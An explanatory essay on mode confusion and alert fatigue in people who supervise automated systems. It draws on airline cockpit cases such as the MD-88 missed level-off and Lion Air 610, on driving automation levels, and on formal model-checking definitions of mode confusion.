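# Mode confusion, alert fatigue and the role of explanation in human supervision of automated systems

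## People who supervise automated systems

Mode confusion and alert fatigue are two problems that affect people who supervise automated systems. In mode confusion, a person misunderstands what the automation is doing or will do. In alert fatigue, a person who has received too many useless warnings stops responding properly to warnings in general. Much of the research on mode confusion comes from airline cockpits, and much of the research on alert fatigue comes from hospitals, but both problems also occur in cars, in the centres where analysts watch for computer intrusions, and among people who approve the actions of AI agents. Designers often propose explanation as a remedy for both, meaning that the system should show what it is doing, why, or what it will do next.

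### The supervisor's job

Engineers call this work supervisory control. A person sets goals for an automated system, monitors it and steps in when needed, but does not steer it continuously. In February 1983, nine experts met in Sarasota, Florida, to discuss how to study it. The report of that meeting, *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), describes people who give a computer its starting conditions and adjust it now and then, while the computer reads the sensors and moves the machinery. It compares the computer to a knowledgeable member of staff who stands between the person and the process. It also acknowledges that government and industry were adopting supervisory control even though researchers knew little about how errors arise in it.

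In *Automation*, Thomas Sheridan, the MIT engineer who chaired the meeting, lists six functions of a supervisor: planning, programming the computer, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening if necessary, and learning from experience. Of these, only intervening looks much like operating a machine in the older sense.

Pilots of the Boeing 737-300, a 1980s airliner, are a good example of such supervisors. Their Flight Management System is a computer that can fly most of a route by itself. They type in the route, altitudes and speeds, switch on the automatic functions they want, and then watch. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, surveyed 135 of these pilots and asked when the system had surprised them. In one case, the system surprised a crew even though nothing had broken. The crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control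 told them to level off at 29,000. They leveled off but left the old cruise altitude in the computer. When the aircraft later reached the point where its descent should have begun, it flew straight on, with the autopilot and automatic throttles engaged. By the time the pilots had worked out why, their speed had dropped from 280 knots to 190. When they did start down, the computer used a descent rate of 6,000 feet per minute to get back to the planned path, which set off an alert at air traffic control and took the aircraft up to its maximum speed.

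On a hospital ward, the equivalent might be a bedside heart monitor. A nurse sets limits for the patient's heart rate, and the monitor measures the rate continuously and sounds an alarm when it goes outside them. The monitor doesn't treat the patient, so it fits the term "supervisory control" rather loosely. An infusion pump, which delivers a drug at a rate the nurse has programmed, fits it better. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, give the example of a marathon runner, whose resting heart rate can be below the alarm threshold that many hospitals use. The alarm then goes off constantly and is useless as a warning, even though it is accurate about the heart rate.

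Pilots and nurses can reasonably be discussed together. In *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, Earl Wiener of the University of Miami concluded that automated cockpits demand less physical work from pilots but a great deal of planning, choosing and monitoring. He thought this was probably also true of medicine, nuclear power and manufacturing.

People who write about automation often ask for a "human in the loop", meaning someone who can check or stop what the system does. That person has to notice that something needs attention, understand it, decide what to do, and act, all while intervening can still help. The 737 crew took all of these steps, but late. According to *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998), this is a common pattern. Crews mostly discover a misunderstanding from the aircraft's odd behaviour, seldom from the displays,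 and by then they may have little time left to recover. Jalaeian and colleagues state that a supervisor needs both the ability and the time to intervene, and that one who is overloaded with other tasks will be held responsible for automated actions they could not have controlled.

### Modes, mental models and alerts

A mode is a state in which a system follows a particular set of rules, so the same input can have different effects in different modes. For example, pressing the call button on a smartphone normally places a call, but not in airplane mode. Cockpits have many more modes than phones. Sarter and Woods counted at least five methods of changing altitude with a Flight Management System. In some modes the aircraft follows a whole programmed path, and in others it holds a single value set by the pilot, such as a heading. The mode can also change without a command from the pilot, for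 instance when the aircraft reaches its target altitude or when the computer intervenes to prevent an unsafe speed, so pilots can't keep track of the mode just by remembering which button they pressed last.

Supervisors rely on a mental model, which is what a user believes about how a system behaves and will behave. The 737 crew's model evidently had a gap, since they did not expect a leftover cruise altitude to hold up the descent. Some gap is unavoidable because, as Barshi, Degani and colleagues point out in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, a display simplifies the machine and the user's model simplifies the display. The model also deteriorates without practice and under fatigue and stress. Poor displays make its faults matter more, because the less a pilot can see of what the automation is doing, the more he or she must work out from the model, as Sarter and Woods observed.

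An alert is any signal meant to draw a person's attention, whether an alarm, a pop-up warning or a request for approval. Jalaeian and colleagues rank displays by how forcefully they do this, which they call assertiveness. The least assertive displays simply show information or highlight part of it. More assertive ones offer a recommendation, or interrupt the work until the user acknowledges a message. The most assertive block all further work until the user meets some condition, or take over control entirely. Jalaeian and colleagues advise using force sparingly, because a forceful but misleading interruption can badly damage a person's performance.

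Researchers use the term situation awareness for what a supervisor needs to know at any moment. The engineer Mica Endsley developed the standard account, which has three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean, and anticipating what will happen next. A pilot might perceive that the altimeter still reads 29,000 feet, understand that the aircraft should be descending by now, and anticipate a steep and hurried descent later. Each level depends on the one below. Sarter and Woods noted that a pilot who has trouble monitoring and understanding the automation will also have trouble predicting it.

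### Drivers at Level 2 and Level 3

Cars have brought supervisory control to people with no special training. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full automation everywhere). Levels 2 and 3 matter most here because both still depend on a person in the driver's seat.

At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed at the same time, and the driver must supervise constantly and steer, brake or accelerate whenever safety requires it. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout with SAE's wording for the general public, states that you are still driving even when your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering. At Level 3 you are not driving while the feature is on, but you must drive when it requests this. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a chart from the US road safety agency, describes the Level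 3 driver as remaining available to take over if the system can no longer operate.

The two duties expose drivers to different failures. A Level 2 driver has to notice trouble unaided, possibly after an hour without any. A Level 3 driver can leave much of the noticing to an alert, but then has to understand the situation, decide and act after paying little attention to the road.

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) assigns a level of automation to whichever feature is engaged, not to the car as a whole. Because a single car may have features at several levels, the driver's duty can change during a journey. The level is therefore somewhat like a mode, and a driver can be mistaken about which one applies. The standard also defines roles by what the design expects of people, regardless of what they actually do. A driver who ignores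 the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver. This rule is sensible for a classification, but a person's assigned role is not evidence that they are watching the road.

More capable technology does not necessarily reduce a person's duty to supervise it. *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* (DeMattia, November 2026) describes MB.Drive Assist Pro, a Mercedes system that can drive through a city from starting point to destination. Mercedes classes it as Level 2, and the driver must pay attention, keep both hands on the wheel and be ready to take over throughout.

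### The questions pilots ask

Wiener (1989), in *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, reported on three years of research with crews at two American airlines who flew the Boeing 757, then an advanced aircraft. "Glass cockpit" refers to the electronic screens that replaced dials. The pilots were generally enthusiastic but had mixed feelings about how automation affected their workload and errors. Wiener summarized his findings as the three questions he said pilots most commonly ask in such cockpits: "What is it doing?", "Why did it do that?" and "What will it do next?" Sarter and Woods added a fourth: "how in the world did we get into that mode?" Three decades later, Barshi and colleagues, who credit Wiener with all four, wrote that pilots in modern cockpits still asked such questions.

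Wiener's three questions correspond roughly to the three levels of situation awareness, and the one from Sarter and Woods is about the history behind the present state. All four are requests for explanation, and many designers have concluded that the system should supply the answers. Sanneman and Shah (2022), in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI)*, use the levels of situation awareness to work out which explanations the users of an AI system need. Jalaeian and colleagues propose, among other design rules, that a display should show the current mode, how the system works in that mode, and what would make it switch to another. They also propose that it should show how and why the system is reaching its present decision.

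When a surprised pilot asks why the aircraft did something, we learn that the pilot lacked an answer, but not that one more message on a screen would have prevented the surprise. Sarter and Woods accepted that all the necessary data might already be in the cockpit, but pilots had to find it, piece it together from several displays and interpret it while flying.

Woods and Sarter's list of typical remarks from users of automated cockpits includes both "What is it doing now?" and "Stop interrupting me while I am busy." Mode confusion often arises because too little information reaches the supervisor, and alert fatigue because too much does, so a remedy for one can aggravate the other. Suppose a designer adds a chime and a message for every mode change. Pilots are now more likely to catch a change they did not expect. But they expect most changes, and there may be many during a busy approach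 to an airport, so most of the chimes are useless to them and they have good reason to start ignoring the sound. A designer who then removes the chimes that seem trivial may also remove one that would have alerted pilots to an unexpected change.

According to Woods and Sarter's escalation principle, people must process more information to cope as trouble worsens or events speed up. Any extra work that a computer creates therefore tends to come when they are already busiest. Sanneman and Shah accordingly treat the user's workload as a consideration in deciding what an explanation should contain and how often to give one.

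Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX that crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, had both problems at once. Barshi and colleagues reconstructed the flight from the crew's point of view. As the nose lifted for takeoff, a faulty sensor on the left side set off the captain's stick shaker, a device that rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and it kept shaking. Within seconds, the crew also received alerts that the left and right instruments showed different altitudes and airspeeds, and that there was a difference in "feel pressure". The crew did not know about MCAS, an automatic function that responded to the same faulty sensor by pushing the nose down once the wing flaps were retracted. The captain countered it 21 times and then handed the controls to the first officer, who did not counter it enough, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

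This was closer to overload than to alert fatigue in the strict sense, which is a lasting decline that builds up with exposure to many alerts of little use. Barshi and colleagues think that fear and the unrelenting warning probably made it harder for the pilots to reason through the problem, and that the first officer's difficulty finding the right checklist was a likely symptom. They suggest that designers could make crews aware of such a hidden function with a conspicuous mode indication, an alert or better training. On flight 610, a new alert would have had to compete with a shaking control column and at least three other warnings.

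## What mode confusion is

Mode confusion is a mismatch between the mode a system is in and the mode its user thinks it is in, or between what a mode does and what the user thinks it does. The Lion Air crew did not know that MCAS existed, which is an extreme case of the second kind. A mode error is an action, or a failure to act, that would have been right in a different mode. An automation surprise happens when automation does something its user did not expect, or fails to do something the user expected. Mode awareness is knowing which mode the system is in, what it does in that mode and what it will do next.

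Bredereke and Lankenau (2002) give an example in *A Rigorous View of Mode Confusion*. A cordless phone rings in its cradle. Lifting the handset answers the call, but the owner then presses the button that usually answers it, and cuts the caller off. The owner's belief that the call was not yet connected is mode confusion. Pressing the button is a mode error, and the dead line is an automation surprise. An owner who wasn't sure whether lifting the handset had answered the call would have lacked mode awareness without having mode confusion, and might have said hello before pressing the button.

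### Mode errors in simple devices

Norman (1980), in *Errors in Human Performance*, observed people using an office photocopier on which they had to choose settings such as one-sided or two-sided copying. One common error was what he called a mode error, which he defined as believing the task to be in mode I when it is actually in mode J. He listed separately the "default error" of assuming, without checking, that the machine was on its usual settings. A default error can easily be a mode error too, as when the previous user has left the machine on two-sided copying.

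Norman distinguished mistakes, in which a person forms the wrong intention, from slips, in which the intention is right but the action goes wrong. He classed mode errors as slips and described them as erroneous classifications of the situation. This is awkward because he also gave misclassification as a cause of mistakes. The owner of the cordless phone is hard to place for the same reason. Their intention to take the call was good and they pressed the button they meant to press, but they had a false belief about the phone. It therefore helps to distinguish the belief (mode confusion) from the action (mode error), especially as a person can be confused for some time before acting.

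### Systems that change mode on their own

Norman's photocopier did nothing until someone pressed a button. Sarter and Woods pointed out that the original research on mode error dealt mainly with devices like this, such as word processors, whose users worked at their own pace. A writer who forgets that a word processor is in overwrite mode does no damage until they type. These are errors of commission, meaning that the person does something wrong.

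A system that changes mode on its own can then run for a long time without input, so its supervisor can make an error by doing nothing. Sarter and Woods called this failure to intervene an error of omission. The 737-300 crew who flew past their descent point made this error when they left the aircraft alone, although it was not going to start descending by itself.

Sarter and Woods also argued that a mode error is a joint breakdown of person and machine, in which the person loses track of the mode and the same action or indication means different things in different modes. They thought the older concept of mode error was too narrow for modern automation. In their view, a supervisor needs mode awareness, which they defined as the ability to track and anticipate what the automation does. Anticipation matters because a wrong setting may have no visible effect for a long time, during which the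 supervisor is confused but not yet surprised. Shared controls make this harder because one operator may be able to change a setting without the other's consent.

They doubted that a long search for the "right" definition of mode awareness would be constructive, and wanted researchers to study the mental processes behind it, such as the control of attention. That is reasonable advice for psychologists, but an engineer who wants a computer to search a design for possible confusions needs a more exact definition.

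### A formal definition

*Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions* (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2004) sets out to define mode confusion. Its example is Rolland, a powered wheelchair with sonar sensors, a laser range finder and a computer between the joystick and the motors. Normally the user steers. If there is an obstacle ahead, the software works out from the joystick which side the user wants to pass on, steers round the obstacle and then returns to the original heading. If the chair is about to hit something, the software stops it. The software makes these mode changes without a command from the user.

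The definition treats the wheelchair as a black box, because users cannot see the internal state of its software. It starts from events, such as the user pushing the joystick forward, the chair starting to move, or a wall coming closer than 70 centimetres. A trace is a sequence of events that can occur, such as "joystick forward, chair moves forward" in any working wheelchair.

Traces describe what a system can do, but users also notice when something fails to happen. After someone dials a number, a telephone should give either a ringing tone or an engaged tone. Suppose it stays silent. The only event so far is "dial", which is a perfectly normal trace, so a comparison of traces would reveal nothing wrong. Bredereke and Lankenau therefore use refusals as well. A refusal set is a set of events that the system may block after a given trace. A trace paired with a refusal set has the technical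 name "failure", which does not imply that anything has broken. The silent phone has this failure:

("dial", {ringing tone, engaged tone})

After the user dials, the phone may produce neither a ringing tone nor an engaged tone. An ordinary user's mental model does not include this failure, because the user expects to hear at least one of the tones.

Refinement is a way of comparing two such descriptions. Let S be a specification and P a system that is supposed to meet it. P is a failures refinement of S, written S ⊑ P, if and only if

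traces(P) ⊆ traces(S) and failures(P) ⊆ failures(S).

The first condition means that P never does anything that S rules out, and the second means that P never blocks anything that S requires. For mode confusion, the user's mental model replaces the specification, so the question is whether the machine conforms to that model.

Users know the machine only through their senses, which have gaps and delays, so the comparison is between the behaviour they perceive and the behaviour they expect to perceive. Bredereke and Lankenau also reduce both to what matters for safety. For example, Rolland's speed command can be any whole number from −42 to 84 centimetres per second, but the reduced version has only the values standstill, slow and fast.

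| Symbol | In words | Example from the wheelchair |
|---|---|---|
| REQ | What the system actually does in its surroundings | The chair stops for an obstacle close beside its rear end |
| REQᴹ | The user's mental model of that behaviour | "It goes where I steer unless something is in the way" |
| SENSE | What the user's senses convey | No view of anything behind the user's head |
| SENSEᴹ | What the user believes about those senses | "I can see every obstacle that matters" |
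| SENSE(REQ) | The behaviour the user perceives | The chair stops for no visible reason |
| SENSEᴹ(REQᴹ) | The behaviour the user expects to perceive | The chair keeps turning |
| SAFE (added as a subscript) | The same thing, reduced to what matters for safety | Standstill, slow or fast, instead of an exact speed |

An automation surprise, in this scheme, exists whenever the perceived behaviour is not a failures refinement of the expected behaviour:

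SENSEᴹ(REQᴹ) ⋢ SENSE(REQ)

Mode confusion occurs exactly when the same relation fails between the two safety-relevant versions. A mode is a potential future behaviour in one of these reduced versions. Steering angles of 30 and 35 degrees are different states of the wheelchair, but they belong to the same mode if the difference does not affect how the wheelchair avoids obstacles.

This makes mode confusion a special case of automation surprise, the kind that bears on safety. Usually, though, "surprise" means an event, and "confusion" means a condition that may lead to one. Safety is not essential to the definition, since one can strip a system down for other purposes. In *On Preventing Telephony Feature Interactions which are Shared-Control Mode Confusions*, Bredereke applied an informal version of the definition to telephones and found 12 mode confusion problems among 22 standard examples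 of undesired feature interactions. He expected some human factors researchers to disagree with parts of the formal definition and offered it as a basis for discussion.

The table's example comes from a confusion that Bredereke and Lankenau found. The user pushes the joystick fully forward and to the right, and the chair sets off at full speed in a right-hand curve. He sees an obstacle at a safe distance, but then the chair stops. According to his model, the chair should have kept turning at full speed, so the sequence ending in a standstill is a trace of the perceived behaviour but not of the expected behaviour, and refinement fails. The chair stopped because its back swings outwards in a curve, towards a second, much closer obstacle that he cannot see. He thinks he is in control, but the chair is in its avoidance mode.

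They discovered this problem while writing the descriptions. They then found two more confusions they hadn't known about using FDR, a program that compares two such descriptions exhaustively. In one, the user could give a second joystick command before feeling the chair respond to the first. They did not think this was serious in practice, because human senses are fast enough to clear up the confusion before it makes driving difficult. The definition can therefore include confusions that are not serious in practice.

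After they had dealt with all three problems, FDR showed that no others remained, but this result held only for Lankenau's mental model and only while that model stayed the same. Lankenau was an expert user who could write his expectations directly in the formal language. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) cites the definition as the rigorous one and notes that extracting an accurate mental model from an operator is still a challenge.

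Each part of the comparison in this definition can also go wrong in a way that causes mode confusion. The user may have false beliefs about the machine, miss or misperceive an event, or leave out something relevant when simplifying their model of the machine for the task. Even with a correct model, the user may lose track of the current state, for example by forgetting which mode they selected.

### Hard cases

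Bredereke and Lankenau resolved the problem of the hidden obstacle by correcting the user's beliefs about his own senses. He still could not see behind him, but he now knew that the chair might stop for something out of view. His model allowed for the chair to stop or keep going, so the mode confusion was gone. By the same reasoning, a user who knows that she cannot predict what the machine will do next is not confused, though other researchers would still say she is. Nancy Leveson and her colleagues, for example, attributed mode confusion to any divergence between the user's model and the machine's, which Bredereke and Lankenau took to mean that the two must match exactly.

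Ignorance should be separated from confusion because someone who knows she is uncertain has a reason to watch closely. But under the formal definition, a user who expected anything at all could never be confused, because every possible behaviour would be a refinement of her model, and she would be useless as a supervisor. Bredereke and Lankenau recognised a milder form of this problem, in which the user has to keep every possibility in mind and may soon have too many to track if nothing happens to narrow them down. They therefore saw little promise in teaching users about the limits of their senses, and recommended that the machine indicate what it has detected. On Rolland, a light could show that the chair is avoiding an obstacle.

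A mismatch may also never lead to an unexpected response. Bredereke and Lankenau illustrate this with a machine that has four modes and a user who knows of only three. If she gives the input *a* four times, every response is the one she expects. If she gives *a*, *b*, *a*, *a*, her model stops matching the machine at the second input, but only the fourth response is unexpected. Refinement covers every possible sequence of inputs, so under the formal definition the mismatch exists even if she never presses *b*. A false belief that no sequence could expose, such as thinking that Rolland detects walls by radar, is not mode confusion.

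If a user cannot perceive a dangerous difference in the machine's behaviour, what she perceives may match what she expects even though the machine is doing something else. Bredereke and Lankenau therefore say that designers must first make sure users can perceive every safety-relevant event. Otherwise, a match is only weak evidence that the machine is behaving as expected.

A user can name the mode correctly but be wrong about what it does, as Lankenau was. He knew when the wheelchair was halted, but he thought that stopping it always returned the wheels to straight ahead. In fact, the user can turn the wheels while the chair is halted, and may have to do so to get round an object directly in front. The formal definition classes his mistake as mode confusion, and a sign reading "halted" would not have corrected it.

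How might an experienced user come to believe such a thing? Gow, Thimbleby and Cairns, in *Automatic critiques of interface modes*, suggest that people learn rules that almost always hold and miss the exceptions. Let A be the set of states that make up a mode, and B the set of states in which some rule holds. They call A an approximate subset of B if

|A ∩ B| / |A| ≥ ρ

where ρ is a threshold close to 1 that the designer chooses. Suppose a phone's menu has 50 screens, and the cancel button returns to the start from 48 of them. The ratio is 0.96. Users will probably learn that "cancel" goes back to the start and be caught out on the other two screens. If the button worked that way on only five screens, they would be unlikely to form the rule in the first place.

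Disagreeing with the automation is different from mode confusion. A Rolland user may know that the chair is about to brake, believe there is enough room to pass, and be annoyed when it stops. She is not confused, because she predicted its behaviour correctly.

Mode confusion can be hard to distinguish from misuse by watching what a driver does. *Raising Awareness for Confusion* (Plum and Shi, 2025) describes a driver who replies to a text message from their spouse while using a Level 2 system. If the driver believes the car is in a more automated mode, in which texting would be acceptable, they are experiencing mode confusion, and the texting is a mode error. If they know they should be watching the road and reply anyway, researchers call it misuse. A confused driver may also behave correctly, either by luck or because the car's interface nudged them into it. Counting inappropriate actions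 is therefore a poor way to measure mode confusion. Plum and Shi know of no standard test for mode awareness and recommend combining several measures.

### An objection: the problem is perception

In *Designing To Support Awareness*, Hourizi and Johnson argue that breakdowns of awareness in aviation will become less frequent only with a model that explains and predicts them. In earlier papers they had doubted whether preventing mode confusion alone would reduce crashes caused by automation surprises. As Bredereke and Lankenau summarise their view, the underlying problem is a "knowledge gap", in which pilots do not perceive enough to keep track of the mode. Hourizi and Johnson blamed this on confirmation bias and selective perception. A pilot who is sure of the mode notices the evidence that fits and overlooks the rest, and so may miss the correct mode even when it is on the display.

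Bredereke and Lankenau reply that their definition already covers this. They treat selective perception as an imperfection of SENSE and group the resulting confusion with those caused by missing an event, in this case for psychological reasons. The reply succeeds as a point about definitions, because a pilot who overlooks a mode change and then expects the wrong behaviour has mode confusion, whatever made him overlook it.

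Hourizi and Johnson wanted an explanation, however, and here their objection has force. If what pilots perceive depends on what they already believe, SENSE changes with those beliefs, unlike a fixed filter such as the blind spot behind a wheelchair user's head. Nobody could then write it down without a theory of how beliefs direct attention. Bredereke and Lankenau concede that an accurate description would be difficult to obtain, but they think this does not matter because designers should repair perception first and apply the formal comparison afterwards. That leaves the hardest part of the problem to psychologists, as Bredereke and Lankenau more or less acknowledge. Adding an indicator also may not prevent confusion, since a pilot can misread or ignore it.

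### How researchers on driving use the term

In research on automated driving, Plum and Shi found that definitions of mode awareness differ greatly. Some researchers define it as the driver's understanding of the system's current and future status in its present mode. Others also include knowing which other modes the car has. One group distinguishes Type 1 awareness, general knowledge of the modes and what they do, from Type 2, knowing which one is active.

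The meaning of "mode confusion" varies accordingly. Many researchers use it for any lack of mode awareness, which would include a driver who knows that she is unsure. One team applies it only to drivers who understand the modes but are wrong about which is active. This narrower definition would exclude Lankenau's error about the halted wheelchair. It also has a practical drawback, because a clear dashboard label could eliminate mode confusion by definition while drivers still misunderstood what the labelled mode does. Plum and Shi treat mode confusion as a matter of degree, because a driver's knowledge may be partly right.

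It is less clear whether the term covers confusion about one's own duties. Plum and Shi judge a driver's behaviour by whether it fits the driver's role, and they list knowledge of one's responsibilities as one influence on that behaviour. But when they set out how awareness leads to behaviour, they assume the driver understands these responsibilities. The formal definition concerns only what the machine does, so it might seem to exclude duties.

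A false belief about one's duties often rests on a false prediction about the system. Suppose a car has a Level 2 mode and a Level 3 mode that both steer and brake while the driver's hands are off the wheel. The driver can count on a request to take over only at Level 3. A driver who looks away at Level 2 because she expects a warning has wrongly predicted what the car will do, so she has mode confusion even under the formal definition.

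Another driver might know that the car may not warn her, but look away because she thinks the manufacturer is now responsible for watching the road. She predicts the car's behaviour correctly but is wrong about what she is required to do. Driving researchers have reason to count her error as mode confusion, since the levels of automation are partly defined by what the driver must do. To detect it, however, they would have to ask her whose job it is to watch the road, because she would correctly answer any question about what the car will do next.

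## How design produces mode confusion

Pilots of the MD-88, a 1980s airliner, had good reason to believe that an autopilot set to stop climbing at a certain altitude would stop there, because it normally did. The exception applied only in the last few seconds of the climb, after the autopilot had begun to level off.

### A missed level-off at 5,000 feet

Everett Palmer of NASA reported the problem from a study of 22 airline crews flying realistic two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) retells the event and rebuilds it as a small computer model.

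The MD-88's "pitch mode" determines how the aircraft climbs or holds its height. Four pitch modes matter here:

- VERT SPD (vertical speed) climbs at the rate set on a dial, such as 2,000 feet per minute.
- IAS (indicated air speed) climbs at whatever rate keeps the airspeed at a chosen value.
- ALT HLD (altitude hold) stays at the current altitude.
- ALT CAP (altitude capture) levels the aircraft off smoothly as it nears the target altitude. The autopilot enters this mode by itself.

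The pilot can separately arm altitude capture. If it is armed, the autopilot switches to ALT CAP near the target altitude and to ALT HLD on arrival. Without it, an aircraft climbing in VERT SPD or IAS keeps climbing indefinitely. The trouble arises because the autopilot also disarms the capture when it enters ALT CAP.

The crew in the simulator had abandoned a landing and leveled off at 2,100 feet when they received clearance to climb to 5,000. The captain set 5,000 feet in the altitude window, which armed the capture, and selected VERT SPD at about 2,000 feet per minute. Passing 4,000 feet, he pushed the IAS button. Three seconds later the autopilot switched to ALT CAP, and "ALT" disappeared from the small window that lists armed modes. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute. This put the autopilot back into VERT SPD, with nothing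 armed to stop the climb. As the aircraft went through 5,000 feet he said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." He pressed the altitude hold button and switched off the automatic throttle, and the aircraft leveled off at about 5,500 feet while a voice warning repeated "altitude".

New Electronics' *Implications for interface design when software and hardware disagree* reports that the episode took less than 20 seconds, and that Palmer thought how crews avert disaster in such cases is as important as what goes wrong. This captain was evidently watching his altitude, and he caught the error within 500 feet, but in real traffic another aircraft might have been using that airspace.

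If he had turned the wheel a fifth of a second earlier, the capture would still have been armed and he would only have changed the rate of climb. He must already have been reaching for the wheel when the mode changed, because a tenth of a second is too short to read the new mode and decide to ignore it. Afterwards he wrongly concluded that the capture had not armed. It had armed, and his own adjustment had cancelled the level-off, but the window for armed modes would have been blank in either case.

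### The autopilot and the pilot as two state machines

A state machine describes a system as a set of states and the events that move it from one to another. *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions* (Rushby, Crow and Palmer, 1999) uses one state machine for the pilot's beliefs and another for the autopilot.

The pilot's machine has three states: no capture, capture active, and altitude hold. The capture button switches between the first two. If the aircraft reaches the target altitude while a capture is active, the machine moves to altitude hold. Choosing VERT SPD or IAS during a capture does not affect the capture, because in this model the pitch mode controls how the aircraft climbs and the capture controls where it stops.

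The autopilot's state machine has four states because "capture active" covers two of them. In the first, the capture is armed and waiting. In the second, the autopilot is in ALT CAP and flying the level-off. Choosing VERT SPD or IAS is harmless in the first state but cancels the capture in the second.

A pilot's mental model can be simpler than the autopilot and still be adequate. She may know that ALT CAP exists and regard it as the autopilot's way of carrying out the capture, which works as long as nothing she does can expose the difference. Checking this means comparing her model with the autopilot's behavior through every possible sequence of events. Bredereke and Lankenau later did much the same for their wheelchair.

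Rushby used a program called Murφ (pronounced "Murphy"). He described the real autopilot with two variables, the pitch mode and whether the capture is armed, and the pilot's belief with one, which he called ideal_capture. Six rules change these variables. Four represent the pilot's actions (selecting VERT SPD, IAS or ALT HLD, or pressing the capture button), and two represent the aircraft nearing its target and arriving there. The belief and the autopilot are consistent when

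ideal_capture = (capture_armed or pitch_mode = ALT CAP).

In words, the pilot should believe that a capture is active exactly when it is armed or the autopilot is already flying it. Murφ applies the rules in every order, keeps track of the states it reaches, and stops if the condition fails. On a desktop computer of the time it took 0.24 seconds to find this sequence:

| Event | Pitch mode | Capture armed? | Pilot believes a capture is active? | Consistent? |
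|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | VERT SPD | No | No | Yes |
| Pilot arms the capture | VERT SPD | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the target | ALT CAP | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot selects VERT SPD | VERT SPD | No | Yes | No |

This is the simulator event without the irrelevant details. The third row is consistent even though the capture is no longer armed, because the autopilot will still level off. The pilot's belief becomes false only when she acts on it.

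### Repairs that caused new surprises

Nancy Leveson, a software safety engineer, and Palmer had already found the fault by examining a formal description of the autopilot by hand. They proposed keeping the capture armed throughout the level-off and disarming it only when the autopilot enters ALT HLD. A pilot who turned the wheel during the level-off would then change the climb without removing its limit.

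When Rushby added this repair to his model and ran Murφ again, it found another mismatch. If the pilot arms the capture and then presses altitude hold partway up, the repaired autopilot enters ALT HLD and therefore disarms the capture, but the pilot still believes it is armed. If she then resumes the climb, the aircraft will go through its target as before. Leveson and Palmer had not reported this problem, although they had warned that their repair might conflict with other design goals or make the autopilot switch rapidly between pitch modes.

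Rushby next let altitude hold suspend the capture instead of disarming it. Murφ then found a third surprise, in which the pilot arms the capture, the autopilot enters ALT CAP, and the pilot presses the capture button again to cancel. She believes nothing will stop the climb, but the autopilot keeps leveling off. Rushby saw no obvious best solution, so for simplicity he made the button do nothing during ALT CAP. Murφ then explored all seven reachable states and found no error.

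That last repair is less convincing than the result suggests. A single rule in Rushby's program updates both the autopilot and the simulated pilot's belief when she presses the capture button, and his change blocks the whole rule. The change therefore alters the pilot's mental model as well as the autopilot. She now expects the button to do nothing during ALT CAP, a mode her original mental model did not include. A real pilot who pressed the button without having learned this exception would wrongly believe she had cancelled the capture.

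He also modeled a forgetful pilot by adding a rule that could reverse her belief at any moment, and Murφ found many errors. He then added a cockpit light that is on exactly when the capture is armed, and had the pilot correct her belief from the light before every action. With both changes, her belief matched the autopilot after every action. But the proof covers only a pilot who always looks at the light. The real MD-88 already had a window for armed modes, and the captain in the simulator turned the wheel without registering that the window had gone blank. Only experiments can show how much a better display would help.

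### Six features that invite confusion

Rushby's method needs a mental model to compare with the machine. Leveson and her colleagues started from the machine's design instead, and in 1997 they listed six features that can lead to mode confusion. *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, by Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues, lists them as ambiguous interfaces, inconsistent behaviour, indirect mode changes, lack of appropriate feedback, limits on operator authority, and unintended side effects.

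An interface is ambiguous if the same input or display means different things in different modes. *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design* (Rodriguez, 2000), a master's thesis, gives the example of a word processor whose user thinks it is ready to insert text when it is waiting for commands. The program then treats the typed letters as instructions. Norman studied this older kind of mode error.

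Inconsistent behaviour makes a system hard to learn, because what a person learns in one situation is misleading in another. Rodriguez and colleagues found an example in a flight management system that they had partly invented, using the pilot's guide for the MD-11 airliner. If the aircraft descends more than five knots too fast, the message "ADD DRAG" appears, and the pilot has to apply the speed brakes. If it is too slow, the similarly worded message "REDUCE DRAG" appears, but the pilot need not act, because the computer will add thrust if the speed falls to ten knots below the target.

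An Airbus A330 crashed at Toulouse in June 1994 on a test flight with a simulated engine failure. Butler, Miller and colleagues, in *A Formal Methods Approach to the Analysis of Mode Confusion*, cite the crash as an example of inconsistent behaviour with much higher stakes. The autopilot unexpectedly entered its altitude acquisition mode, the only mode without pitch protection. A pilot could have learned from the other modes to expect that protection in this one too.

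The MD-11-style system also illustrates missing feedback. If the aircraft is still above a speed limit when it comes within 750 feet of the altitude where the limit begins, the computer stops the descent. The aircraft flies level until it has slowed to three knots below the limit, then resumes its descent. The pilot sees a message that the aircraft has exceeded the speed limit, but the mode display stays the same throughout. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest adding messages for when the descent stops and when it resumes. They leave it to human factors experts to decide whether the danger justifies a change.

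The organization of the written specification may explain such omissions. Rodriguez noticed that the part defining this overspeed mode contained almost nothing about displays, while the rules for the "ADD DRAG" message were in a different part, with no link between the two. An engineer could therefore complete the logic of the mode without considering what the pilot would see.

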